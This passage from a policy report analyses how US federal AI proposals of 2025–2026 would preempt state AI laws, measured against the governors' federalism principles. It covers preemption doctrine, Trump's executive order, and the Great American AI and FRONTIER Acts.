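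The stage test gives perhaps its least sensible result in this case. Further training of this kind, called fine-tuning, counts as development in the Great American AI Act, and ARI's definition of a developer likewise includes anyone who substantially modifies a model. So the dental chain would become a developer, and its mistake a federal concern. Under the reach test, North Carolina would deal with a health business that had endangered patients there, as it would if the clinics had printed the same advice in a leaflet.

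Retraining can also create a national danger, such as when someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and publishes a version that helps people break into computer networks. Both tests favour federal authority in this case. Finding the person responsible might still be difficult, and the original developer could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

Lawmakers would have to decide how much alteration turns a user into a developer. They could measure the computing power used in retraining, but a small amount may be enough to remove a safeguard. They could also ask whether the model has gained a dangerous ability, but someone would have to test it. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argues that rules on development are hard to define and easy to get around. A rule that assigns development to one level of government and use to another has the same problem. American Action Forum's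 *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also treats where to draw the line as an open question.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment in Utah

Suppose Utah runs a pilot in which a company's AI prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose from only a few creams, and physicians check its decisions closely at first.

Under both tests, Utah has authority over this case. The company is using AI to treat patients there, and states have long decided who may practise medicine within their borders. A pilot like this would also support the governors' position, because Utah could try something that others might find reckless, starting with a low-risk condition and close supervision, and other governors could see the results before deciding whether to copy it.

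If the maker of the underlying model changed it halfway through the pilot, Utah could suspend the prescribing, but under a strict stage test it could not tell the maker how to train the next version. The federal government may also have a claim to authority that doesn't depend on the line between developing and using AI. Federal law already bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones, as Bullock notes. If that law covered the prescribing software, Utah would have less freedom to set its own terms, even for patients in Utah.

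## When federal law overrides state law: preemption and the governors' test

Congress could override any state AI law, as federal law already overrides state rules on medical devices. Stanciuc reports that the Council's four leaders, speaking on Bloomberg This Weekend, urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards. How much authority the states would lose depends on the form of preemption Congress chose, and the governors have promised to judge that choice by a written test.

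### How a federal law displaces a state one

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties prevail over state law. The clause doesn't give Congress any power to legislate, so Congress must rely on a power granted elsewhere in the Constitution. For AI, it would usually rely on its power over commerce among the states, which easily covers software that companies sell nationwide. Congress can also use that power to strengthen the states. The Center for the Study of Federalism gives the example of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which empowered states to regulate insurance.

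If a federal statute is valid, courts determine how much state law Congress meant to displace. Some statutes, such as the medical-device law, state this explicitly. Lawyers call this express preemption, and disputes about it are mostly over what a phrase in the statute means.

If the statute doesn't address preemption, a court may still conclude that federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. This is called field preemption, and nuclear plant safety is a standard example. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants because the state gave economic reasons rather than safety ones. A state defending an AI law might try a similar argument.

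Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Courts can usually tell whether a company can obey both, but the federal purpose is harder to work out, as two cases about cars show. In 2000 the Supreme Court stopped a lawsuit against Honda for leaving an airbag out of a car, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Mazda later made a similar argument when a family sued it over a lap belt on a rear inner seat. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the federal standard had let Mazda install either a simple lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. In 2011 the Court let the suit go ahead because preserving the manufacturers' choice had not been an important federal aim.

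Courts traditionally start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' long-standing powers. The governors' Principles of Federalism quote a 2009 Supreme Court decision that states this assumption. But in 2016 the Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause, so states have less protection from a badly worded clause than the 2009 decision suggests.

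### A 24-hour rule meets a 72-hour rule

Suppose a state requires developers to report a serious security breach within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 72 hours. If a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights, the state report is due at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the federal report at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

If Congress wrote nothing about state law, the state deadline would probably survive, since the developer can obey both laws by filing early with the state. The developer's best argument would be that Congress chose 72 hours on purpose, perhaps so that companies could repair a weakness before others learned of it. A court that agreed would find the state rule preempted, as the lawsuit against Honda was. If 72 hours was just a convenient number, the Mazda case would be the closer precedent.

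Congress can avoid the uncertainty by choosing one of three designs. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling bars states from exceeding the federal standard. A moratorium suspends state AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal standard replaces them.

| Federal design | The state's 24-hour rule | When the first report is due |
|---|---|---|
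| Floor of 72 hours | Stays in force | Tuesday, to the state |
| Ceiling of 72 hours | Loses its force | Thursday, to the federal agency |
| Moratorium with a 72-hour federal rule | States cannot enforce it until the ban ends | Thursday, to the federal agency |
| Moratorium alone | States cannot enforce it until the ban ends | Never |

A floor also protects residents of states with weak laws. If another state allowed 96 hours, the developer would still have to file the federal report by Thursday. Under a ceiling, a state might be able to keep its own 72-hour rule, but only if Congress allowed states to copy the federal standard.

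A moratorium is milder than a ceiling only if Congress lets it expire, which would bring the 24-hour rule back into force. Congress can also renew it. In 1998, Congress passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016.

Any of these designs can include a savings clause, which lists the state laws a federal statute leaves in force. Every state has a law about notifying people whose personal data has been stolen. If a ceiling came with a savings clause for those laws, and the thief had taken customer records along with the weights, the state could still enforce its data-breach deadline but not its AI deadline for the same theft. A court can still block a state-law claim despite a savings clause. The car-safety statute in the Honda case had one for ordinary injury suits, and the Court blocked the suit anyway.

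### The governors' test

The National Governors Association adopted the first version of its Principles of Federalism in 1993, long before anyone proposed a law on AI, and has revised it nine times since. The association's general position is that preemption "must be the exception rather than the rule". It strongly discourages preemption in areas of traditional state responsibility, including public health and safety, education, insurance, injury law and business regulation. Most uses of AI that worry governors fall into at least one of these areas.

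The more specific criteria can be applied to two bills, one imposing a ten-year moratorium with no federal standard and the other setting the 72-hour reporting rule for frontier models as a minimum that states can exceed.

| The governors' criterion | Ten-year moratorium | 72-hour floor |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is national, and states alone or in regional compacts cannot deal with it | Fails for local uses of AI, which it also covers | Passes, since a stolen frontier model can do harm anywhere |
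| Congress states clearly that it intends to preempt | Can pass | Can pass |
| Preemption goes only as far as a clearly stated national objective requires | Fails, unless the objective is to have no state rules | Passes |
| The law accommodates earlier state action where possible | Fails | Passes |
| States with stricter standards may keep enforcing them | Fails | Passes |
| States with similar standards may keep them | Fails | Passes, but companies may have to file twice |
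| States may enforce the national standard | Fails, because there is no standard | Depends on the bill |

The moratorium does badly on this test, which is unsurprising because governors wrote it. Its supporters' one good reply would be that the Principles allow preemption when the national interest is at risk, and Trump's December 2025 order describes the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. If state laws generally slow American companies down, displacing all of them is arguably no more than the objective requires. The Principles don't name anyone to decide whether that is true. But under the Principles, Congress should still leave stricter state standards in place, which a moratorium cannot do.

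The sentence about stricter standards protects states that "have developed" them, so Congress could let California keep an existing 24-hour rule, forbid Ohio to copy it, and still claim to have respected the governors' wording. Ohio would have to rely on another passage, which opposes displacing "supplemental state statutes" without a clearly articulated national interest.

The Principles also ask Congress to let states keep standards similar to the federal one. This is hard to reconcile with the governors' November request to avoid duplication, because similar standards lead to duplication.

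A federal ceiling on how strictly states can regulate frontier model development is the most difficult case for the governors. Some members of Congress will read the November text as offering Congress exclusive control over this area. But such a ceiling would fail the governors' test under the Principles if it overrode stricter state laws on frontier developers. The Council cannot easily apply that test as promised and also accept such a ceiling, unless it treats "should" in the text as leaving room to bargain.

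Even a federal floor can conflict with the Principles. They oppose unfunded mandates, so a bill that made state offices collect and analyse incident reports would need to fund that work. They also reject any requirement that states enforce federal law, a position supported by Supreme Court rulings. Congress can allow Maryland to enforce the 72-hour rule but can't order it to.

### The ten-year ban and the defence bill

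The first serious attempt at a moratorium was a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI, included in the 2025 budget package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort and argued that state regulation would impede the market's growth. Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority. But the Senate's rules require everything in it to concern the budget, so the Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money.

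In July 2025 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The count overstates opposition to preemption, since Cruz also voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed and the provision was clearly going to lose. The vote still showed that hardly any senator wanted to defend a long ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them.

Four months later Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking for support to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the defence bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because Congress passes it every year. Trump backed the idea on social media, asking for one federal standard instead of what he called a patchwork of 50 state regimes. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology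 told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defence. Congress passed the defence bill without it.

### What Trump ordered in December 2025

With Congress unwilling to legislate, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directed several agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress created a national framework.

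The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggests two grounds for those challenges: that a law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the task force may also use any other legal basis the Justice Department can find.

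The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list were to lose access to certain broadband money. Once the list was published, the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

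Under a less noticed passage, agencies were to consider limiting other discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law, or that accepted a moratorium by signing a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasted.

The order exempts child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI only from the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress, which became the framework of March 2026. Commentators sometimes describe the exemptions as broader, but the task force may still challenge a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department may still put one on its list.

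### Why an executive order cannot preempt

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, and a president cannot make a statute alone. Trump partly concedes this in his order, which says the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. A company that ignored a state AI law could not use the order as a defence in court.

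An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority that Congress has given it. The Federal Communications Commission would therefore have to find authority over AI models in statutes about telephones, broadcasting and cable. The Federal Trade Commission's task was to write a policy statement, which tells companies how the agency interprets the law but doesn't bind a judge. The governors' Principles are stricter than the courts because they accept preemption only by an act of Congress.

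The task force can challenge some state laws without arguing preemption, because the Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. But states have done fairly well against such claims lately. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere. A state AI law is not invalid merely because it affects a company in another state.

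### What the government may ask in return for money

The broadband condition relies on a different power, the federal government's ability to offer states money on terms it could not impose directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court also required that states be able to understand a condition when they accept the money, and that the condition relate to the purpose of the programme. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid funds, ruling that an offer can be so large that it becomes coercion. The governors' Principles turn these decisions into a demand that conditions on funding be in a statute, unambiguous, relevant and proportionate.

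Trump's condition applies to the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, known as BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The money at stake is what remains after states pay to build networks, which the order calls non-deployment funds. This came to about $21 billion, an average of roughly $375 million for each of the 56 states, territories and districts in the programme.

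A state would have trouble proving coercion because a single payment of that size is small compared with Medicaid funding, which supplied over a tenth of the average state's budget in the 2012 case. The state would have a better argument that Congress never set the condition. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the order relies on the parts of the BEAD statute about approving states' plans and using the funds. Congress wrote those provisions for a broadband programme and did not mention state AI laws.

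Trump's lawyers evidently anticipated the relevance problem. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks and the AI applications that run on them. AI services use the internet, but so does nearly every business a state regulates. If that link is enough, the department could attach a condition about banking or online gambling to the same money.

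### What the order had produced by December 2026

The clearest court result concerned Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order singled out. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by software used for decisions such as lending, college admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the move as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

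The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex but excused discrimination meant to promote diversity. The order suggests two other grounds, which the department did not use. A win on equal protection would threaten other laws built like Colorado's but would not affect a 24-hour reporting rule.

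It is unclear whether the task force was involved in the case. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions, and officials did not immediately answer when Axios asked about a connection (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had repealed the law. That same month, the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that still mentioned the repealed one (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

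In August the Justice Department again supported xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to produce fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view of a case. Minnesota's law resembles the child-safety measures that people assume the order exempts, but the exemptions apply only to the White House's draft bill, so they don't prevent the department from opposing such laws in court.

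A year of litigation had thus produced two known filings, both in lawsuits by one company against laws in two states. The task force is easy to confuse with another Justice Department group, announced in November 2026. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes that group as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

The funding condition had produced mostly delay. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, along with guidance on the leftover broadband money. Five days before the deadline, Arielle Roth, the official in charge of the programme, postponed the guidance, including the part on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). At the end of June, Roth told a House subcommittee to expect the guidance "this summer",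 according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

In September, the department said it would spend some of the remaining BEAD money on a new round of bidding to build networks and announce other permitted uses later (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear about the rest (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). As of early December, no state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law.

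The threat can still do harm, because a legislator considering an AI bill has to weigh it against several hundred million dollars that may or may not depend on it. Delays in the guidance prolong that uncertainty. The administration has also shown that it will use broadband money to influence other state policies. In November California accepted its main BEAD grant but disputed the conditions, because it wanted to keep enforcing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and on basic telephone service, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

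### Who objected, and what the association did

State officials from both parties objected at each stage. More than 260 state legislators opposed the ten-year ban, calling it "reckless", and Republican governors sent Congress the letter that their party association published. When the idea returned in the defence bill, the National Conference of State Legislatures asked for "partnership, not preemption", according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025). NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, wrote to Congress that preempting the states before a federal framework existed would put safety and privacy at risk.

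The attorneys general had the most direct interest, because they enforce many of the laws in question. In November 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 36 attorneys general. The letter cited state laws on deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting software that a ban could block. The signers included those of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, the four states whose governors would later lead the Council.

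Few of these officials opposed federal law as such. The attorneys general asked Congress to work with states on regulation, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 urged it to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Doug Robinson, NASCIO's executive director, suggested a federal floor that states could build on, according to *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (Route Fifty, 2026). He also expected the court battle over Trump's order to last for years.

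NASCIO, the National Conference of State Legislatures and three other organisations warned in a joint statement that Trump's order created uncertainty about federal funding. They proposed a working group of federal, state and local officials. The National Governors Association did not sign the statement. In March 2026 it published a summary of the order and the White House framework, giving no opinion on either document and naming a contact for members' questions.

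The association waits for agreement between the parties, so it could hardly sign a protest that criticised a Republican president's order by name. The revised Principles of Federalism gave governors an easier way to object. Without mentioning Trump, Republican governors could agree that only Congress may preempt state law and that conditions on federal money should be set by statute.

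## The proposals before Congress, compared with what the governors ask

Governors of both parties agreed that only Congress may displace state law. By late 2026, Congress had several competing plans for doing so. The White House sent it a framework in March. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad draft in June and a narrower bill in July. On 19 November, three days before the governors published their principles, Trahan announced a revision of the July bill, and an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared the same day.

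### The White House framework of March 2026

Trump's December order had told his advisers to draft recommendations for a national law. They published these on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which gives Congress aims but no bill text. Kim's *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles* lists six areas, including child protection, free speech and "American AI dominance". The National Governors Association's summary counts preemption as a seventh.

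The framework would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House treats it as a matter of interstate commerce and national security. They also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. For example, a state could prosecute a man for using an image model to make fake nude pictures of a neighbour, but it could not fine the model's developer for what he did.

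The limit on burdening lawful uses of AI is the hardest to reconcile with the governors' principles, which leave regulation of AI's use to the states. Suppose Indiana required employers to test their hiring software for bias every year. Using such software is lawful, and an employer would call the yearly test an undue burden. Indiana would then have to go to federal court to defend a rule about its own employers.

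The framework would preserve general state laws that protect children and consumers or punish fraud, along with state rules on zoning and on a state's own use of AI. The word "general" matters because a consumer-protection statute that covers every business would survive, while one written for companion chatbots might not, even if it protected the same people. The White House also wants Congress to act on parental controls and safeguards against self-harm, so children would get some federal protection in place of any state protections they lost. On data centres, the framework may leave the states more power than the governors asked for, since it preserves state authority over siting, while the governors listed "infrastructure" for federal leadership.

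States would get little federal regulation of frontier models in return. The White House wants to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, with no new body to write AI rules. It would ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced systems, which meets part of the governors' request. But the association's summary mentions no requirement for independent evaluation or incident reporting, the governors' two most specific requests.

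Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators from the states with the leading AI laws criticised it. The article added that the framework put the federal government in conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states.

### The Great American AI Act

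Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing it. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that someone would govern AI in any case, and that the remaining question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework.

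Unlike the White House, they proposed binding federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire licensed outside reviewers to check it. These developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking the rules could cost $1 million a day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system on $100 million a year, up from about $15 million.

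In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, lists exceptions for laws that apply to everyone, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. State laws on companion chatbots would therefore be unaffected, according to *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

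*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorts the affected state laws into two groups. The draft bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning Congress would adopt similar national rules that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

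Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft makes no such distinction. It would preempt all of these laws in the same way, but the consequences for residents would differ. Californians would still have a federal version of the frontier safety law, but only voluntary federal standards in place of the watermarking duty. For training data, the federal disclosure rules would cover only frontier developers. Trahan's staff defended this limit by pointing out that California's law makes no exception for small companies. The governors might sympathise, because they also want rules that do not keep small companies out of the market.

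The draft would remove some of the substance of the state frontier laws. For example, a state that wanted to be told about stolen model weights within 24 hours would usually have to accept the federal deadline of 15 days. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed a useful test: a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The draft nearly passes that test on frontier safety but clearly fails it on watermarking.

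The three-year limit makes the preemption easier to accept. Trahan's staff said the limit would force Congress to stay engaged. States would also regain their power on a set date, although Congress could extend the preemption, as it repeatedly extended the ban on internet access taxes.

The draft's provisions on workers also go further than those of any other proposal. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of some mass layoffs. The draft would also require them to disclose in the notice when AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of lost jobs it accounted for. The Labor Department would publish forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI and spend a year studying a possible assistance programme for workers whom AI displaces. These measures mostly provide information, which would help states plan their own training programmes. Workers who lost their jobs in the first year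 would get a more informative notice but no new money.

LawAI judged the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but argued that Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the sponsors moved toward both over the next seven weeks.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has nine sections and drops the June draft's provisions on workers.

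The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace state requirements on developers in only three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, independent evaluation of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The bill defines catastrophic risks as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

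This is much narrower than a ban on regulating development. California's training-data law would probably survive, because a summary of training data seldom has much to do with catastrophic risk. That is good for state power but less good for the start-ups that have to comply, so two of the governors' principles conflict here. A state could apparently also forbid the release of a frontier model that lacked some safeguard, since such a rule requires no disclosure, audit or report. The developer might reply that the state was obstructing the federal scheme, the argument Honda won with in the airbag case.

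The bill's savings clause preserves general laws, state rules on how deployers use AI, and a state's own purchases of AI. It also preserves laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, and mentions content that promotes self-harm. The protection for deployer rules applies only if the state puts no obligations on developers about training or release, but the protection for laws on minors has no such condition. If a companion chatbot encouraged a thirteen-year-old to hurt herself and Ohio wanted its maker to change how it trained the model, the state would have a better case under this bill than under the June draft. That draft protects state laws on deployment but has no special exception for children.

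Within its three areas, however, the July bill is stricter on the states. Its preemption has no end date, and it bars a state from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. California might argue that its frontier law can stay because it is an existing obligation, while a developer would answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties. The sponsors evidently meant something closer to the developer's reading, because the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by naming those laws in the bill.

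The clause on incident reporting is also broader than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". It covers reports to a government about safety incidents "involving an AI model", with no minimum size for the model or the harm. If a state required makers of companion chatbots to report cases in which adults hurt themselves after long conversations, a company could argue that the federal bill displaced that duty, and the exception for minors would not apply. A judge might, however, read the clause more narrowly because of its heading.

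The bill leaves a more serious gap for smaller models. The federal duties apply only to models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the limits on states cover developers of any AI model. For a model just below the threshold, a state could not require an outside audit of catastrophic risks, and the federal government would not require one. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing power, and only Congress could then extend the federal duties to them. Governors who want the federal government to take responsibility for national risks should object to this combination of narrow federal duties and broad limits on states more than to anything else in the bill.

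Duties for developers above the threshold increase with size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. The most demanding reviews would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. This protects small companies, as the governors wish, but because a developer has to meet both figures, one that had spent $10 billion on training and not yet sold anything would have only the lightest duties.

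The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. Had the bill been law in June, the administration could hardly have used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 if it believed the model posed such a risk. Of all the provisions in the proposals, this one most clearly has the federal government accept the role the governors want it to have.

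State attorneys general could choose to receive the developers' reports and to sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The governors ask for this kind of shared enforcement in their Principles of Federalism. Because participation is optional, no state would be forced to spend money on a federal programme.

Some critics of the June draft came to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI has its own reasons to favor the bill, which requires audits. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, liked the bill's uniformity and contrasted it with a patchwork of fifty state regimes in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

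### The revision and the outline of 19 November

After the elections, Trahan gave up part of that uniformity by revising her bill to let stronger state standards stand. The bill would now set a federal floor rather than a ceiling in the areas it covers. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she announced a summary of the revised bill and promised the full text later.

The full text will need to define "stronger." A 24-hour deadline is plainly stronger than a 15-day one, but other rules are harder to compare. A state might require two audits a year by reviewers who see only a company's documents, while the federal law requires one audit by reviewers who can test the model itself. The state would call its rule stronger because the audits are more frequent, and the developer would disagree. Congress could let the state rule stand as an addition to the federal one or have an agency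 compare them. Otherwise, judges would have to decide.

The SAFE AI Act was at an even earlier stage. Its outline can show what its sponsors intend, but courts would rely on the wording of a statute to decide which state laws it overrides. The June and July texts came from the same two lead sponsors, yet would treat California's training-data law in opposite ways. Governors therefore have good reason to wait for the SAFE AI Act's wording before they support or oppose it.

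### Why more than one proposal fits the governors' wording

| Proposal | What it preempts | For how long | What it saves | Who enforces it | The governors' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | State laws on AI development; undue burdens on lawful use; penalties on developers for what others do | No end date in the association's summary | General laws on children, consumers and fraud; zoning; a state's own use of AI | Existing federal regulators | Gives Washington the national role, but without required safety reviews or incident reports, and limits state power over use |
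| Great American AI Act, June | State laws specifically on developing models | Three years | General laws, common-law remedies, laws on use and deployment | Federal and state attorneys general | Meets the requests for safety reviews and incident reports; partly meets the one on workers; overrides stricter state laws on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | State duties on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reporting | No end date | General laws, rules for deployers, protection of minors, a state's own use of AI | Federal attorney general and state ones who opt in | Meets the requests for safety reviews and incident reports; nothing on workers; overrides stricter state laws in its three areas |
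| Trahan's revision, November | Leaves stronger state standards in force | Full text to come | Stronger state standards | Full text to come | Closest to the Principles of Federalism; risks duplication |

The governors ask for federal action on the national risks of developing AI and for state power over its use. The June draft divides the work almost exactly that way. Obernolte could say that the July bill does too, and that the governors want federal and state rules to avoid duplication, which a single national reporting system would achieve. Trahan could answer that the governors promised to judge preemption by their Principles of Federalism, under which states with stricter standards may keep enforcing them. All of these claims would be fair readings of the governors' text, which gives the federal government a duty but not an exclusive one.

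The White House framework is harder to reconcile with the principles. It appears to divide roles as the governors do, but it omits their two most concrete requests and would let companies challenge state rules on how AI is used, which the governors consider a matter for the states. Republican governors who endorsed the principles can support the president's wish for a national standard and still say that this version asks states to give up too much for too little in return.

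Read with the Principles of Federalism, the governors' text favours Trahan's revision on preemption. It favours no single proposal on every issue, since the July bill would do more to prevent duplicate reports and the June draft is the only House text known to offer workers anything. A governor might ask Congress to add the June draft's worker provisions to the revised bill and to accept one federal report in place of several state ones, while leaving states free to set stricter safety rules.

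### Where things stood in December 2026

Obernolte hoped legislation would pass before the end of the year, which left very little time. The House bill needed a majority in that chamber and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, and bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends in early January. Even in June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had described the path through both chambers as difficult.

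A dispute over a Senate committee on AI added to the uncertainty. Committees decide which bills the full chamber is likely to consider, and senators rarely give up a committee's subject willingly. The July bill would send the Commerce Department's reports on emergency orders to the Senate's commerce and judiciary committees, so at least two committees already have some claim to AI.

In January, Obernolte will be in the minority and his fellow sponsor Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, will be in the majority. A Democratic House has less reason to accept a ceiling than Trahan had in July, when she needed Republican leaders to bring the bill to a vote. Her revision may therefore be a better guide to the next House bill than the text Obernolte introduced. But the six or more Republican senators whose votes the Democrats will need may be less willing to support her version.

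Trump's veto is the larger obstacle. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, and the July bill includes fines of $1 million a day. The section on emergency orders would also limit the president's own freedom to restrict a model. Trump has wanted federal preemption more than anything else from Congress, and the November revision offers him less of it. He is therefore probably least likely to sign the version that best meets the governors' test.

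A compromise might bring back the June draft's time limit. Congress could set a federal ceiling on audits and incident reports for three years and let stricter state laws return afterwards unless it voted to renew the ceiling. If the law passed in early 2027, Trump would get a uniform standard for the rest of his term, which ends in January 2029, and states would get their power back about a year later. The governors would have to accept a temporary breach of their Principles and trust a later Congress not to extend it.

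By early December, neither the White House nor the leaders of Congress appeared to have replied publicly to the governors. Two weeks of silence is weak evidence of what either will do, because the principles came out on the Sunday before Thanksgiving and were addressed mainly to the incoming Congress. The passages that the next bill's sponsors quote from the principles, if any, will be a better sign.

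## Independent safety reviews and incident reports for advanced models

The governors' two most concrete requests, as Stanciuc reports them, are independent safety reviews of advanced models and reports of serious security breaches and safety incidents. California and New York have laws on frontier models that already cover part of this, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would do another part. The details of these laws and promises show how much either request could vary depending on how it is written.

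### Tests, audits and certification

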